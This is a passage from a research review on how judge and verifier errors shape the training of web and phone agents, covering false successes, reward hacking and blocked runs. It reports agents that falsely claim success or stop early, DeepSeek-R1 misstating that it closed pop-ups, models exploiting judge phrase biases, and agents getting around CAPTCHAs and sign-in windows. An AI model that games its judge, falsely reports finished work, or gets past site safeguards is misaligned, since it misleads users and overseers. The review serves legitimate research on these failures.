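| | Ignoring available filters or skipping required steps |

An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add it to the cart gets full process credit. The run still fails on outcome because the cart is empty.

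The marking scheme can also drop a criterion that turns out not to apply. In one task, the user asked how much a window seat cost on a direct AirAsia flight between Singapore and Langkawi on certain dates, and asked to be told if there were no flights. The scheme gave 2 points for running the search, 7 for checking whether direct flights existed and 4 for reporting the price. Flights existed, and the agent got 10 of 13 points (0.77), just short of a pass. If there had been none, the price criterion would have been dropped, and the same work on the other two would have earned 9 of 9.

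All this depends on the verifier identifying the cause correctly. An empty results page may mean that nothing meets the conditions, or that the agent misspelled a name or left an old filter on. A login wall may also be easier to get past than it looks. In one run that Awadallah and colleagues describe, LinkedIn showed a sign-in window over its job listings, and the agent closed it and carried on. If the agent had reported that LinkedIn required an account, the screenshot would have seemed to support the claim.

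People disagree more about process than about outcome. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, two annotators judging the same run agreed on the outcome 80% of the time and on the process 73% of the time. When the researchers compared the annotators' point scores instead, with 0.8 as the pass mark, agreement fell to 69%. The verifier was also less reliable on process. Among 106 runs on live websites, it passed 20% of those that people rated as process failures and 8% of those they rated as outcome failures. In a second set of 140 runs, labeled in-house, the rates were 4% and 1%.

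### How blocked runs enter Fara-1.5's training data

Awadallah and colleagues used the process score to select training runs for Fara-1.5 (June 2026). They required a score of at least 0.8 for runs on live websites and describe no additional check of the outcome. A run that ends with a clear report of a CAPTCHA or a sold-out product can therefore be used in training as a good example.

Their other two filters would often let a blocked run through. In one, a model rates the run's efficiency from 1 to 5 and rejects anything below 4, mainly to remove loops and unnecessary actions. Reporting a login wall immediately is efficient, while an agent that tries several ways around the wall is more likely to fail this check. The blocked runs that pass may therefore be mostly those in which the agent stopped quickly. The other filter rejects runs in which the agent took an irreversible step without the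 user's permission, and a blocked agent usually doesn't reach such a step.

An earlier safeguard discards a run if the agent asks its simulated user a question that would lead to a forbidden action, such as logging in. This removes runs in which the agent asks for a password at a login wall, but not those in which it reports the wall and stops.

Awadallah and colleagues probably want some of these examples, since they have their task-writing model make some practice tasks impossible on purpose, though they don't report how many. The best an agent can do on such a task is to say that it is impossible, and a strict outcome filter would discard that answer unless the user had asked for it. Blocked runs are also useful because Fara-1.5 trains on each step separately, so it still learns navigation from a run that navigates well to a login wall. However, it can also learn to give up from the final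 step.

The process threshold also lets through failed runs in which nothing blocked the agent. In the LinkedIn run, the user wanted five listings for chemistry research jobs in Madison, Wisconsin. The agent met no obstacle, but one listing was in Verona, a different town, so the run failed on outcome. Its process score was still 0.94. This was a test run, but a training run with the same score would have passed the correctness filter.

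Runs that pass on process but fail on outcome may be common. The GPT-5.4 agent that produced the training runs scored 79.6% on process and 57.4% on outcome in WebTailBench v1.5, a test on live websites. So at least 22 of every 100 runs were of this kind, or at least 28% of those that passed on process. Rosset and colleagues found a similar gap for a GPT-5 agent, which scored 63.5% on process and 39.9% on outcome on an earlier version of the test.

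Obstacles explain only part of the gap. An error analysis of GPT-5.4's WebTailBench runs found page failures, CAPTCHAs or login walls in at most 12% of them. Sold-out products and closed businesses would add to this figure. Obstacles may be more or less common in the training data than on the test, because the training tasks were different and the efficiency filter removed some runs. The gap also arises because the marking scheme can deduct only a few points for a mistake that ruins the result, as in the LinkedIn run.

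To keep the honest reports and remove most of the near misses, a developer could accept a process pass without an outcome pass only when the verifier finds an uncontrollable obstacle. The Universal Verifier already labels such obstacles in its failure diagnosis. Awadallah and colleagues do not report trying this rule.

### Feasible tasks that the agent calls impossible

An agent can also report an obstacle that doesn't exist. In the travel-time run that Lù and colleagues describe, the agent found the driving time but then used its last command to report the task as impossible. The judge passed the run without considering what that command meant. A judge might make this error less often if its instructions explained what each of the agent's commands does.

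The error is harder to catch when the answer never appeared on the screen. If an agent reports that a shop has no gift cards, the recording may show none because the shop doesn't sell them or because the agent looked in the wrong menu.

Some tests, such as OSWorld, WebArena and WorkArena++, include impossible tasks to see whether agents recognize them. WorkArena++ is the harder of the two ServiceNow sets that Lù and colleagues used, and 21 of the 100 tasks they took from it are impossible. They do not report how accurately judges graded these tasks. If an agent only has to say that a task is impossible, without explaining why, then one that said so for all 100 tasks would succeed on 21% of them, while the best agents in the study succeeded in 18% of their WorkArena++ runs.

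A judge that readily accepts claims of impossibility will look accurate on impossible tasks, but it would also pass an agent that wrongly gave up on the other 79 tasks. Anyone testing a judge on such claims needs to include both possible and impossible tasks and report the results separately.

### CAPTCHAs and pop-ups on the open web

In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), paid participants submitted 109 tasks of their own, watched two agents attempt each one on live websites, voted for the better agent and marked the steps that went wrong. The five models dated from early 2025 and included o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The three recurring problems were CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners, and agents that went directly to a web address. The researchers then built a separate set of tasks to study each problem.

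Agents based on o4-mini tried a wider variety of ways around CAPTCHAs than the other agents did. Whether a judge should reward a workaround depends on the method. Looking up the same fact on another website is legitimate, but defeating the CAPTCHA may break the site's rules against automated visitors. A judge that checks only the outcome would reward both.

DeepSeek-R1 consistently misled users about closing pop-up banners. It cannot process images, so it worked from a list of the page's elements and could not identify the banners. A judge that reads only the agent's text could not tell that a banner was still open. Seeing the screen might not have helped the judge much either. When Anupam and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of runs, it agreed with the original users 79% of the time from the text alone and 68% of the time when it was also given an animation of the run. The sample was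 so small that this gap amounts to two or three tasks.

DeepSeek-R1 received the highest rating in the users' votes despite its false statements about pop-ups. A banner that covers the page for a person doesn't necessarily stop an agent that selects elements from a list, so many of these statements may not have affected the result.

### Blocked runs missing from tests of judges

Researchers often remove blocked runs before they measure a judge's accuracy. For OSReward, Sun and colleagues automatically discarded runs with persistent anti-bot blocks, network failures or frozen screens before anyone labeled them, so that each remaining failure would be the agent's fault. This makes the labels clearer, but the reported false positive rates don't cover the access problems that are common on live sites.

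Other collections have similar gaps. Xue and colleagues left out websites protected by CAPTCHAs, and He and colleagues left out those that required a CAPTCHA or a login. Lù and colleagues replaced the default search engine in one of their tests because it blocked automated browsers and so made the tasks impossible.

A judge's error rate on blocked runs could be higher or lower than on other failures. A run that ends on an "access denied" page is easy to reject, but it is harder to reject one in which the agent meets that page and then answers from memory, especially if the answer is plausible and the judge sees only a few screenshots. A developer who trains on live sites would need to label some blocked runs to find out which.

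### How quickly live tasks expire

The best figures on task expiry come from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks that people wrote for real websites. About a year after its release, Pan, Kong and colleagues (*WebCanvas*, 2024) tried 780 of the tasks on the live sites and found that 96 (12%) no longer worked. They had already left out tasks that mentioned specific dates or times, which tend to expire first.

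In 2025, Xue and colleagues checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded solutions. Their count includes tasks that were still possible but whose recorded clicks no longer worked, for instance because the site had moved a menu, and they do not mention leaving out dated tasks. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that tasks began to expire four times as fast.

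Pan, Kong and colleagues turned 542 of their tasks into a new test and had to repair 18 of them within three months. At that pace, about 13% would need repair each year, close to the 12% they had found earlier. Each repair took about half as much human work as preparing the task.

Newer tests need the same upkeep. For WebTailBench v1.5, Awadallah and colleagues revised 270 of the roughly 600 tasks they had published only in November 2025. Some had stale dates and others had ambiguous wording, but the paper doesn't give separate numbers. Xue and colleagues have promised to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) lists 20 tasks and 23 web addresses that the test's developers will regularly recheck by hand, because the reference answers come from those websites. They will archive each old version so that earlier results can still be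 interpreted.

Manual checking is impractical for a training set as large as WebGym, which has 292,000 tasks. If 12% expired in a year, about 35,000 of them would be impossible. Group-relative training should drop these tasks, because every run fails. But if a judge passes 10% of failed runs, and its errors are independent, a group of five failures has a 41% chance of containing at least one false success (1 − 0.9⁵). The group then stays in training, and its only rewarded runs are false successes. Judges often repeat their errors on similar runs, so the false successes would fall in fewer groups.

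### Stale answers and outdated judges

A reference answer can become wrong when the website changes, which is one reason so few of He and colleagues' tasks have a fixed answer. Even if the answer stays the same, a redesign can break a programmed check by moving or renaming the page element it looks for. Pan, Kong and colleagues checked page addresses wherever they could, because a redesign is less likely to change them. A redesign also causes fewer problems for a model judge, because it can read the new page.

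Some tests avoid reference answers for information that changes. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) mostly asks agents to gather information from sources of their choice, and its judges check the final information instead of how the agent found it. The closely related *AgentSearchBench* has 130 such tasks, each with its own judge. The judge follows a tree-shaped marking scheme and checks both the answer and its cited sources. *Mind2Web 2* describes this kind of judge as reliable for answers that vary over time. A cited page can still change between the agent's visit and the judge's check, so the judge may reject a price that was correct when the agent saw it.

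A judge's own knowledge can also be out of date. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as their judge in 2026, but OpenAI released it in April 2025, so its training could not have covered products released after that. If a user asks for the latest model of a phone, such a judge may reject the right one as made up or accept last year's model instead. Yang and colleagues told the judge to trust the screenshots, which helps if the new phone appears in them. None of the error counts described so far has a category for this mistake, so its frequency is unknown.

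Many requests also depend on the date of the run. Rosset and colleagues give examples of requests for a concert in Nashville "this upcoming Saturday" and for jobs posted in the past week. Without the run's date, a judge can't reliably check whether the agent chose the right Saturday. The Legoland request also gives no year. After November 2, an agent could reasonably search for the following year or report that the dates have passed, and the correct verdict depends on which the user would want. Developers can avoid some of these errors by recording the date and time of each run and including them in the judge's prompt.

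### Why runs of one task may not be comparable

Group-relative training assumes that every run in a group faced the same task, but a live website can change between runs. A hotel may have one room left during one run and be sold out by the next. Suppose an agent does equally good work in five runs, but a CAPTCHA stops it in two of them. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.6. The two blocked runs fall 0.6 below the average, so training discourages the actions in them, even though the same actions led to success in the other three. Dropping groups in which every run gets the same reward doesn't help, because the site blocks only some of the runs.

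Running the whole group at the same time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Websites often adjust prices, stock and language to the visitor's location, and some test different layouts on different visitors. Pan, Kong and colleagues list the location of the agent's IP address among the factors that affect results on live sites, and recommend keeping the setup the same throughout.

Website changes over weeks also affect comparisons between agents. If tasks in Online-Mind2Web broke as often as those in WebCanvas needed repair, about 10 of its 300 tasks would break within three months. Left unrepaired, they could lower an agent's score by up to three points even if the agent stayed the same. Awadallah and colleagues reduce such differences by updating dated tasks, averaging three rounds of testing, and retrying tasks through a different browser setup when a site blocked the first attempt.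 Developers can avoid most of these differences by using copies of websites that they can reset.

The verdict can also depend on when the judge checks the website. If an agent picks the cheapest Porsche at noon and a cheaper one is listed at three, the agent was still right. A judge that reads the noon screenshots can confirm this, but one that opens the site in the evening may see the cheaper car and reject the run.

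## How a false reward alters what the agent learns

A false success reinforces the agent's actions just as a real one does, because both receive a reward of 1. The harm depends partly on how many false successes the judge reports, but more on whether some ways of acting produce them more often than others.

### Imitating the runs that a judge passed

In filtered fine-tuning, the share of bad training examples is one minus the judge's precision. That share was 38.5% for the most precise judge that Yang and colleagues tested in ZeroGUI.

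Imitating the runs that the judge passes can still improve the agent, because filtering multiplies the odds of success by the judge's recall divided by its false positive rate. In the earlier example, the judge had 85% recall and a 30% false positive rate, and successes made up 20% of all the agent's runs but 41% of those that passed. An agent that learned to reproduce the passed runs exactly would succeed 41% of the time, and a second round of filtering and imitation would raise this to 67%.

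This calculation assumes that the agent can learn whatever distinguishes successes from failures, and that the judge is equally likely to pass every kind of failure. If the judge passes one kind much more often, that kind makes up a larger share of the examples in each round.

Filtered fine-tuning also discards what the agent could learn from its failures. On OSWorld tasks in a browser, an email program and a media player, the ZeroGUI agent reached 22.4% success by imitating runs collected once in advance. It reached 24.5% by imitating fresh runs as it improved, and 27.2% with group-relative training.

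### How careless work can earn more than careful work

Suppose that a certain way of acting succeeds at a rate *s*. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, it earns on average:

average reward = recall × *s* + false positive rate × (1 − *s*)

The same formula can be written as:

average reward = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × *s*

If the judge's recall and false positive rate are the same for every way of acting, and recall is the larger of the two, a way of acting that succeeds more often always earns more reward. The judge's errors only shrink the differences in reward, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. With 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, two ways of acting whose success rates are 35 points apart earn rewards 28 points apart.

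The ranking can reverse if the false positive rate depends on how the agent acts. This example uses invented numbers, with a recall of 90% in both rows.

| Way of acting | Real success rate | False positive rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works carefully to the end | 40% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.42 |
| Stops early and claims success | 5% | 50% | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.52 |

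Stopping early succeeds only an eighth as often as careful work but earns more reward, so training reinforces it. This happens once the judge passes about 39% of failed early stops. The threshold is lower if the judge also rejects some careful successes. If it passed only 60% of them, careful work would earn 0.30, and stopping early would earn more once the judge passed about 27% of failed early stops.

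An average error rate can hide this problem. If the agent works carefully in 90% of its runs and stops early in the other 10%, the judge passes 90% of successes and 16% of failures. A developer who tested the judge before training would probably accept it. But if training then led the agent to stop early in every run, the average reward would rise from 0.43 to 0.52 while real success fell from 36.5% to 5%. The judge's false positive rate would rise to 50%, although the judge itself had not changed.

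### Why hard tasks are the most exposed

GRPO, the usual algorithm for group-relative training, turns each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the actions in a run:

advantage = (reward of the run − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all eight runs in a group fail and the judge wrongly passes one, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The false success then gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the other runs gets about −0.38. With correct verdicts, all eight rewards would be zero and the group would produce no update.

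| Runs passed out of 8 | Advantage of each passed run | Advantage of each rejected run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

The agent also learns nothing from a group in which the judge passes every run, even if all eight runs failed. A wrong rejection has the largest effect on an easy task. If the judge rejects one successful run and passes the other seven, the rejected run gets an advantage of −2.65.

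On hard tasks, false successes can outnumber real ones. If a judge has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and the agent solves a task 2% of the time, the judge will pass an average of 0.14 real successes and 0.78 failures in a group of eight runs. About 84% of its passes are wrong, compared with 10% when the agent solves the task half the time.

Larger groups do not prevent false rewards from reinforcing failed runs. ZeroGUI used groups of 64 runs. If all 64 failed and a judge with a 10% false positive rate erred independently on each, it would typically pass about six of them, and each of those six would receive an advantage of about +3.

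*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, points out that some versions of the algorithm do not divide by the standard deviation. A lone false success among eight then gets +0.875 instead of +2.65. This removes the extra weight on rare passes, but the update still reinforces the failed attempt.

### What theory predicts when errors are random

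In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how group-relative training proceeds when the judge's errors are random. Their main quantity is Youden's index *J*, the judge's recall minus its false positive rate. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

They follow *p*, the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a particular request. In the simplest version, it changes over time according to:

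d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J* / σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If *J* is positive, wrong answers disappear over time. If it is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The size of *J* affects only how fast this happens, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. They tested the prediction by corrupting rewards while a three-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write Python. Its accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

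The theory rests on several assumptions:

- The reward is either pass or fail.
- The error rates depend only on whether the answer is correct, not on how the model reached it.
- Each update is small and follows the average over many samples.
- The model already gives some correct answers at the start.

The conclusion that errors do not affect the final result also holds only with enough training time. Gupta and Joshi note that random errors lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. Runs on live websites are slow and cost money, which limits training, so an agent that learns more slowly will usually end up worse.

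For most judges that have been measured, *J* is well above zero on ordinary runs. On the full OSReward set, it was 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for Qwen3-VL-30B. On the hard runs, it was 0.40 for Opus 4.8 and almost exactly zero for Qwen3-VL-30B, which passed nearly everything. The theory predicts that an agent whose runs were all like the hard ones would learn nothing from the Qwen judge.

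Gupta and Joshi found that researchers disagree about whether a developer should choose a judge for its precision or its *J*. Rad and colleagues' formula suggests that the answer depends on how hard the tasks are. In large groups, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by *J*/σ, where σ depends on how often the judge passes a run.

| Judge | *J* | Gap on a task solved 10% of the time | Gap on a task solved 90% of the time |
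|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Rejects 30% of successes, passes no failures | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Passes 30% of failures, rejects no successes | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

*Calculated from the formula of Rad and colleagues.*

The two faulty judges have the same *J*, but the strict one separates correct attempts from incorrect ones almost twice as well on the hard task, while the lenient one does so on the easy task. In line with this, false positives were somewhat worse than false negatives in the Python experiments, where the model failed most tasks. With *J* at 0.3, the model reached 14.6% accuracy when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

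Other experiments with random errors only partly fit the theory. In one described by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a set of mathematics problems even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. That error rate corresponds to a *J* of 0.4, which under the theory should only have slowed learning.

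### When the errors depend on what the model does

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained two small open models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where code can check every answer, and built specific faults into the check. With a faultless check, the models improved from about 20% to about 90% correct. Random errors mostly just delayed this improvement.

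The results were very different when the check passed any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of its answers and still did most of the arithmetic. Its accuracy leveled off at 64%, compared with 86% under the faultless check. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

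Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model used the word before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding a common habit that went with worse answers led to collapse. When a common habit went with better answers, the model improved for a while and then stopped, because nearly every answer earned the reward. A rare habit that went with worse answers usually faded. Stopping early on a website is closer to the "python" case, since it replaces the work the task requires.

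A lower false positive rate did not always produce a better model. One faulty check accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. Another accepted close answers only when they were wrong in one direction. The second check passed fewer wrong answers at the start but trained a worse model, probably because it consistently pushed the model to err in that direction.

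False negatives harmed the models much less than false positives did. When the check rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and recovered. An agent can adapt like this only if the judge accepts another way to succeed. If the judge rejects every success on a category of tasks, the agent learns nothing from those tasks.

Using the faultless check in one of every ten training steps was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step.

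These faults were artificial, but real model judges have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model trained against a judge that tended to approve answers with certain opening phrases. Eventually, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the condition under which the reward rises while real performance falls. The paper assumes that the judge stays the same throughout training and never rejects a success, and that training follows a smooth, idealized path. The real success rate is then the pass rate multiplied by precision, so it falls whenever precision drops by a larger proportion than the pass rate rises. For example, if the pass rate goes from 40% to 44% and precision from 75% to 65%, real success falls from 30% to 28.6%.

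In one analysis, two effects determine whether false successes become a larger share of the runs that pass. First, false successes influence each update in proportion to their current share, so an increase in that share tends to lead to further increases. Second, what the model learns from real successes may also make false ones more likely. For instance, an agent that learns to reach the checkout page is closer to completing a purchase, but also to stopping one click short of it. Learning from real successes can also make false ones less likely, and if this effect is strong enough, their share shrinks.

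Moya and colleagues also proved that a developer cannot detect false successes from the training record alone, even if it includes every run, verdict and update, because the record would look the same if all the passed runs had really succeeded. The proof assumes no outside knowledge of what a correct run looks like, but a person who checks a sample of passed runs has that knowledge. In the team's experiments with simple learning problems and a language model, a correction based on such checks reduced false successes and increased real ones.

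### Agents trained under different judges

Concern about imperfect rewards predates these agents. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published scaling laws for language models trained against a reward model, which learns to score answers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the result, imperfect reward models make performance deteriorate predictably. The reward models in that study gave graded scores, so the laws do not directly describe a judge that only passes or fails a run.

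Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of false positive and false negative rewards on agents playing video games in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. The rewards came from vision-language models that scored how closely an agent's play matched a written instruction. Agents trained this way often did worse than agents whose extra reward came only from exploring. When the researchers simulated each error separately, false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did. But these agents received rewards throughout the game, whereas a web agent is usually judged only once, at the end of the task.

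Three studies have trained phone or desktop agents under different judges, although Gupta and Joshi write that no one has yet studied how judge errors affect agent training. All three studies attribute weaker agents to false positives, but their results do not establish that precision matters most.

In ZeroGUI, the trained agent's success followed the judge's precision and not its recall.

| What the judge saw | Precision | Recall | Success of the trained agent |
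|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, with a pass only if four verdicts agreed | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that wrong passes do more damage than wrong rejections because an agent learns what to do from a pass but gets much less guidance from a rejection. However, the differences between the agents are small. In the paper's main tests on all of OSWorld, scores from repeated tests of one agent had a standard deviation of about one point.

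The table also cannot show whether precision is a better guide than *J*, because the ranking by *J* depends on how many failed runs were in the sample used to test the judges. *J* would rank the three judges in the same order as precision if the sample had fewer than about 94 failed runs, and in the opposite order if it had more than about 149.

ZeroGUI also shows that an agent can improve under a poor judge. In the main training, which used the four-verdict rule, UI-TARS-7B's score on the feasible OSWorld tasks rose from 11.3% to 15.8%. This fits the prediction that an agent can learn from a judge that makes many errors as long as real successes still earn more than failures.

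Wang and colleagues trained another version of UI-TARS-7B on the easier tasks of AndroidWorld, a phone-use benchmark with programmed checks. They used groups of eight runs and changed only the source of the reward. They then measured every agent's success with the programmed checks.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy of the verdicts | Best success, easy tasks | Best success, all 116 tasks | Final success, all 116 tasks |
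|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed checks | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

*Accuracy is agreement with human labels on AndroidWorld runs by other agents. "Best" is the highest result at any saved point in training, and "final" is the result after 300 steps.*

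Agents trained on more accurate verdicts performed better. Agents rewarded by programmed checks scored highest, partly because the same checks also determined their final scores.

The last two rows are the most useful for judging the effect of precision, because GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but had precisions of 93.7% and 80.2%. The agent trained under GPT-5.2 reached a higher peak, but the two agents finished level. Wang and colleagues therefore call the advantage of precision suggestive, not conclusive.

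The published figures imply that GPT-5.2 passed about 76% of the successes and 3% of the failures, while Qwen passed about 94% and 14%. Qwen therefore had the higher *J*, 0.79 against 0.72, so choosing by *J* alone would have favored Qwen, even though it did no better. The fuller formula with *J*/σ predicts a close result. It gives GPT-5.2 an advantage of about 10% on tasks the agent solves 20% of the time, and Qwen an advantage of about 7% on tasks the agent solves half the time.

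A judge that is good for training may not be the best one for comparing agents. Across 30 combinations of judging method and model, Wang and colleagues found that a judge's precision did not correlate with how well it ranked agents. Accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, predicted ranking quality well.

The third study, *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses a judge that reads the list of actions and compares the phone's screen with a reference screenshot of the completed task, with the important elements marked. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the model, the judge was 92.1% accurate on more than 300 AndroidWorld runs. StepCritic, an earlier judge without the reference, was 76.8% accurate with the same model. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that StepCritic judged roughly 40% of the failed runs successful, and GSAR at most about 15%.

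StepCritic rejected few real successes, but it gave overly optimistic rewards during training and produced weaker agents than GSAR did. Zhang and colleagues blame StepCritic's false positives for the weaker agents. But GSAR was also far more accurate overall, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of precision from that of overall accuracy.

They also compared GSAR with programmed checks by training an agent with each reward on 42 AndroidWorld tasks and testing it on all 116. The agent's success rate rose from 26.7% (31 tasks) to 30.2% (35 tasks) with GSAR and to 32.8% (38 tasks) with programmed checks, so the results for the two rewards differed by only three tasks.

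All three studies measured their judges on a fixed set of runs, but a judge's error rate can change as the agent learns. Gupta and Joshi cite a test, run outside training, in which the false positive rate of a judge of text answers rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. To notice such a change, a developer has to label new runs from the agent during training and compare the judge's error rates for different kinds of failure.

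## Which judge errors become habits of the agent

A judge's error can reward an agent once by accident. The rewarded behavior becomes a habit only if the agent can repeat it and keep earning reward for it, which some errors make much easier than others.

### When a behavior is worth repeating

A judge's error can become a habit only if the agent first happens to do what the judge wrongly rewards, and long training makes this likely. An agent that does something in 1% of its runs will do it about 540 times in 54,000 runs, the number that Yang and colleagues collected for OpenWebRL.

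The judge must then make the same error when the agent repeats the behavior. If its verdicts vary at random, it rewards different actions each time, and the effects mostly cancel out.

The behavior should also be easier than the real task. A shortcut has an advantage because the agent can carry it out almost every time, whereas it often fails at the real task. The shortcut doesn't earn more for being short, since an outcome reward ignores effort.

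Finally, to become a habit, the behavior must work on many tasks. If a judge misreads one shop's price labels, the agent gains only on that shop's tasks, whereas it can falsely claim to have finished almost any task.

| Judge's error | Does the agent stumble on it? | Does it recur? | Is it easier than the task? | Does it work across tasks? | Risk of a habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false claim to have finished | Often | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | High if the judge reads the agent's text |
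| Passes a run that stopped early | Often | Often, if the last page looks complete | Yes | Yes, where a task has a final step | High |
| Overlooks an unmet condition | Often | Often, if checking it takes a comparison | Somewhat | Many searches and purchases | Medium to high |
| Accepts an obstacle as an excuse | Often on live sites | Often, if the judge can't check the obstacle | Yes | Most sites | High if reporting an obstacle earns reward |
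| Misreads the screen | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually not | Rarely | Low |
| Misjudges a page that has changed | Sometimes | Rarely | No | No | Low |

*The ratings are estimates from the evidence on each error, not measurements.*

False claims of success are likely to become habits because they take only one sentence and seem to raise the judge's score. Advani found that judges rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the text contained words suggesting completion, whether or not the agent had succeeded. False excuses are a risk mainly under a process score like the one used to filter Fara-1.5's training runs, because a strict outcome reward gives no credit for reporting an obstacle.

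The low rating for misread screens may have an exception. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3-VL-8B judge on 123 runs in which a single screenshot settled the verdict, and they always showed the judge that screenshot. As they added more screenshots from the same run, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45% and its recall rose slightly. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect. An agent that opened many extra pages might therefore get a more lenient verdict on almost any task, although this would take more steps.

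### Judged reward that rises without real success

The clearest evidence that an agent can learn to exploit a judge's errors comes from robotics. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a nut-assembly task, with a vision-language model judging whether each attempt had succeeded. Across five training runs, the judged reward rose, but the arm never completed the task according to the simulator. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns more reward without getting closer to the real goal.

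The judge tended to report success too early, for example when the robot arm had only picked up the object. A web judge makes a similar error when it marks a purchase as successful even though the agent stopped at the cart without checking out.

Gumbsch and colleagues then had a second model rewrite the task description given to the judge, and tested each version on clips from three successful demonstrations. On a can-moving task, the judge passed 26.1% of the unfinished clips and all of the finished ones with the original description. With the best new description, it passed none of the unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones. Robot arms trained with the new descriptions succeeded clearly more often in simulation. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, success was about 20% higher after 100 attempts and roughly matched training on a hand-written success test. Only the judge's instructions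 had changed, so its errors must have caused much of the earlier failure.

The can task also suggests that a judge's average error rates predict this risk poorly. The judge's recall minus its false positive rate fell from 0.74 to 0.69, which should have slowed learning slightly if the errors had been random. Learning improved instead, probably because the original false successes had all rewarded the same easily reached moment. The comparison is rough because the rates come from demonstrations rather than the arm's own attempts.

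Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) found no such problem in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*. They trained agents to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated Android phone, using rewards from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. The true reward stayed below the judged one, but both kept rising throughout training. These tasks left little room for shortcuts, because a screen that looks like an open calculator almost always is one. Longer training might still have changed the result.

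Wan and colleagues measured the problem directly on desktop tasks by training a Qwen3-VL-8B agent in separate runs, each with a different source of reward. The tasks came from OSWorld and involved a browser, a presentation program and the operating system. They also applied OSWorld's programmed checks to every run.

| Source of reward | Rise in runs passed by that source | Rise in runs passed by the checks | Gap at the start | Gap at the end | Success on new tasks |
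|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed checks | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 | 25.6% |

*Rises and gaps are in percentage points over 75 training steps. A positive gap means that the judge passed more runs than the checks did. The last column is the average of five tests during training.*

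With CUAJudge, which looks at many screenshots at once, the judged success rate rose by 30 points during training, while the checked rate rose by only 5. CUAJudge was stricter than the checks at the start and far more lenient by the end, so a developer who tested it only before training would have worried about it rejecting successes rather than accepting failures.

A strict judge can prevent a false habit without improving the agent much. OS-Themis stayed stricter than the checks throughout, and the gap between them hardly changed. But real success rose no more than it did under CUAJudge, and the agents trained with the two judges did about equally well on new tasks.

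Programmed checks make mistakes too. Wan and colleagues had a person review 71 runs on which a GPT-5.5 judge and the checks disagreed, and the person agreed with the judge on 48. So some of the extra passes under CUAJudge may have been real successes. But faulty checks could explain the whole 25-point shift only if the agent had moved steadily toward solutions that the checks wrongly reject.

The damage also depended on the agent. One based on UI-TARS-1.5-7B did slightly better on new tasks when trained with CUAJudge (24.5%) than with the programmed checks (22.9%).

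Yang and colleagues saw a similar divergence on live websites in OpenWebRL. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge instead of GPT-4.1, the agent earned higher rewards in training but succeeded much less often on test tasks.

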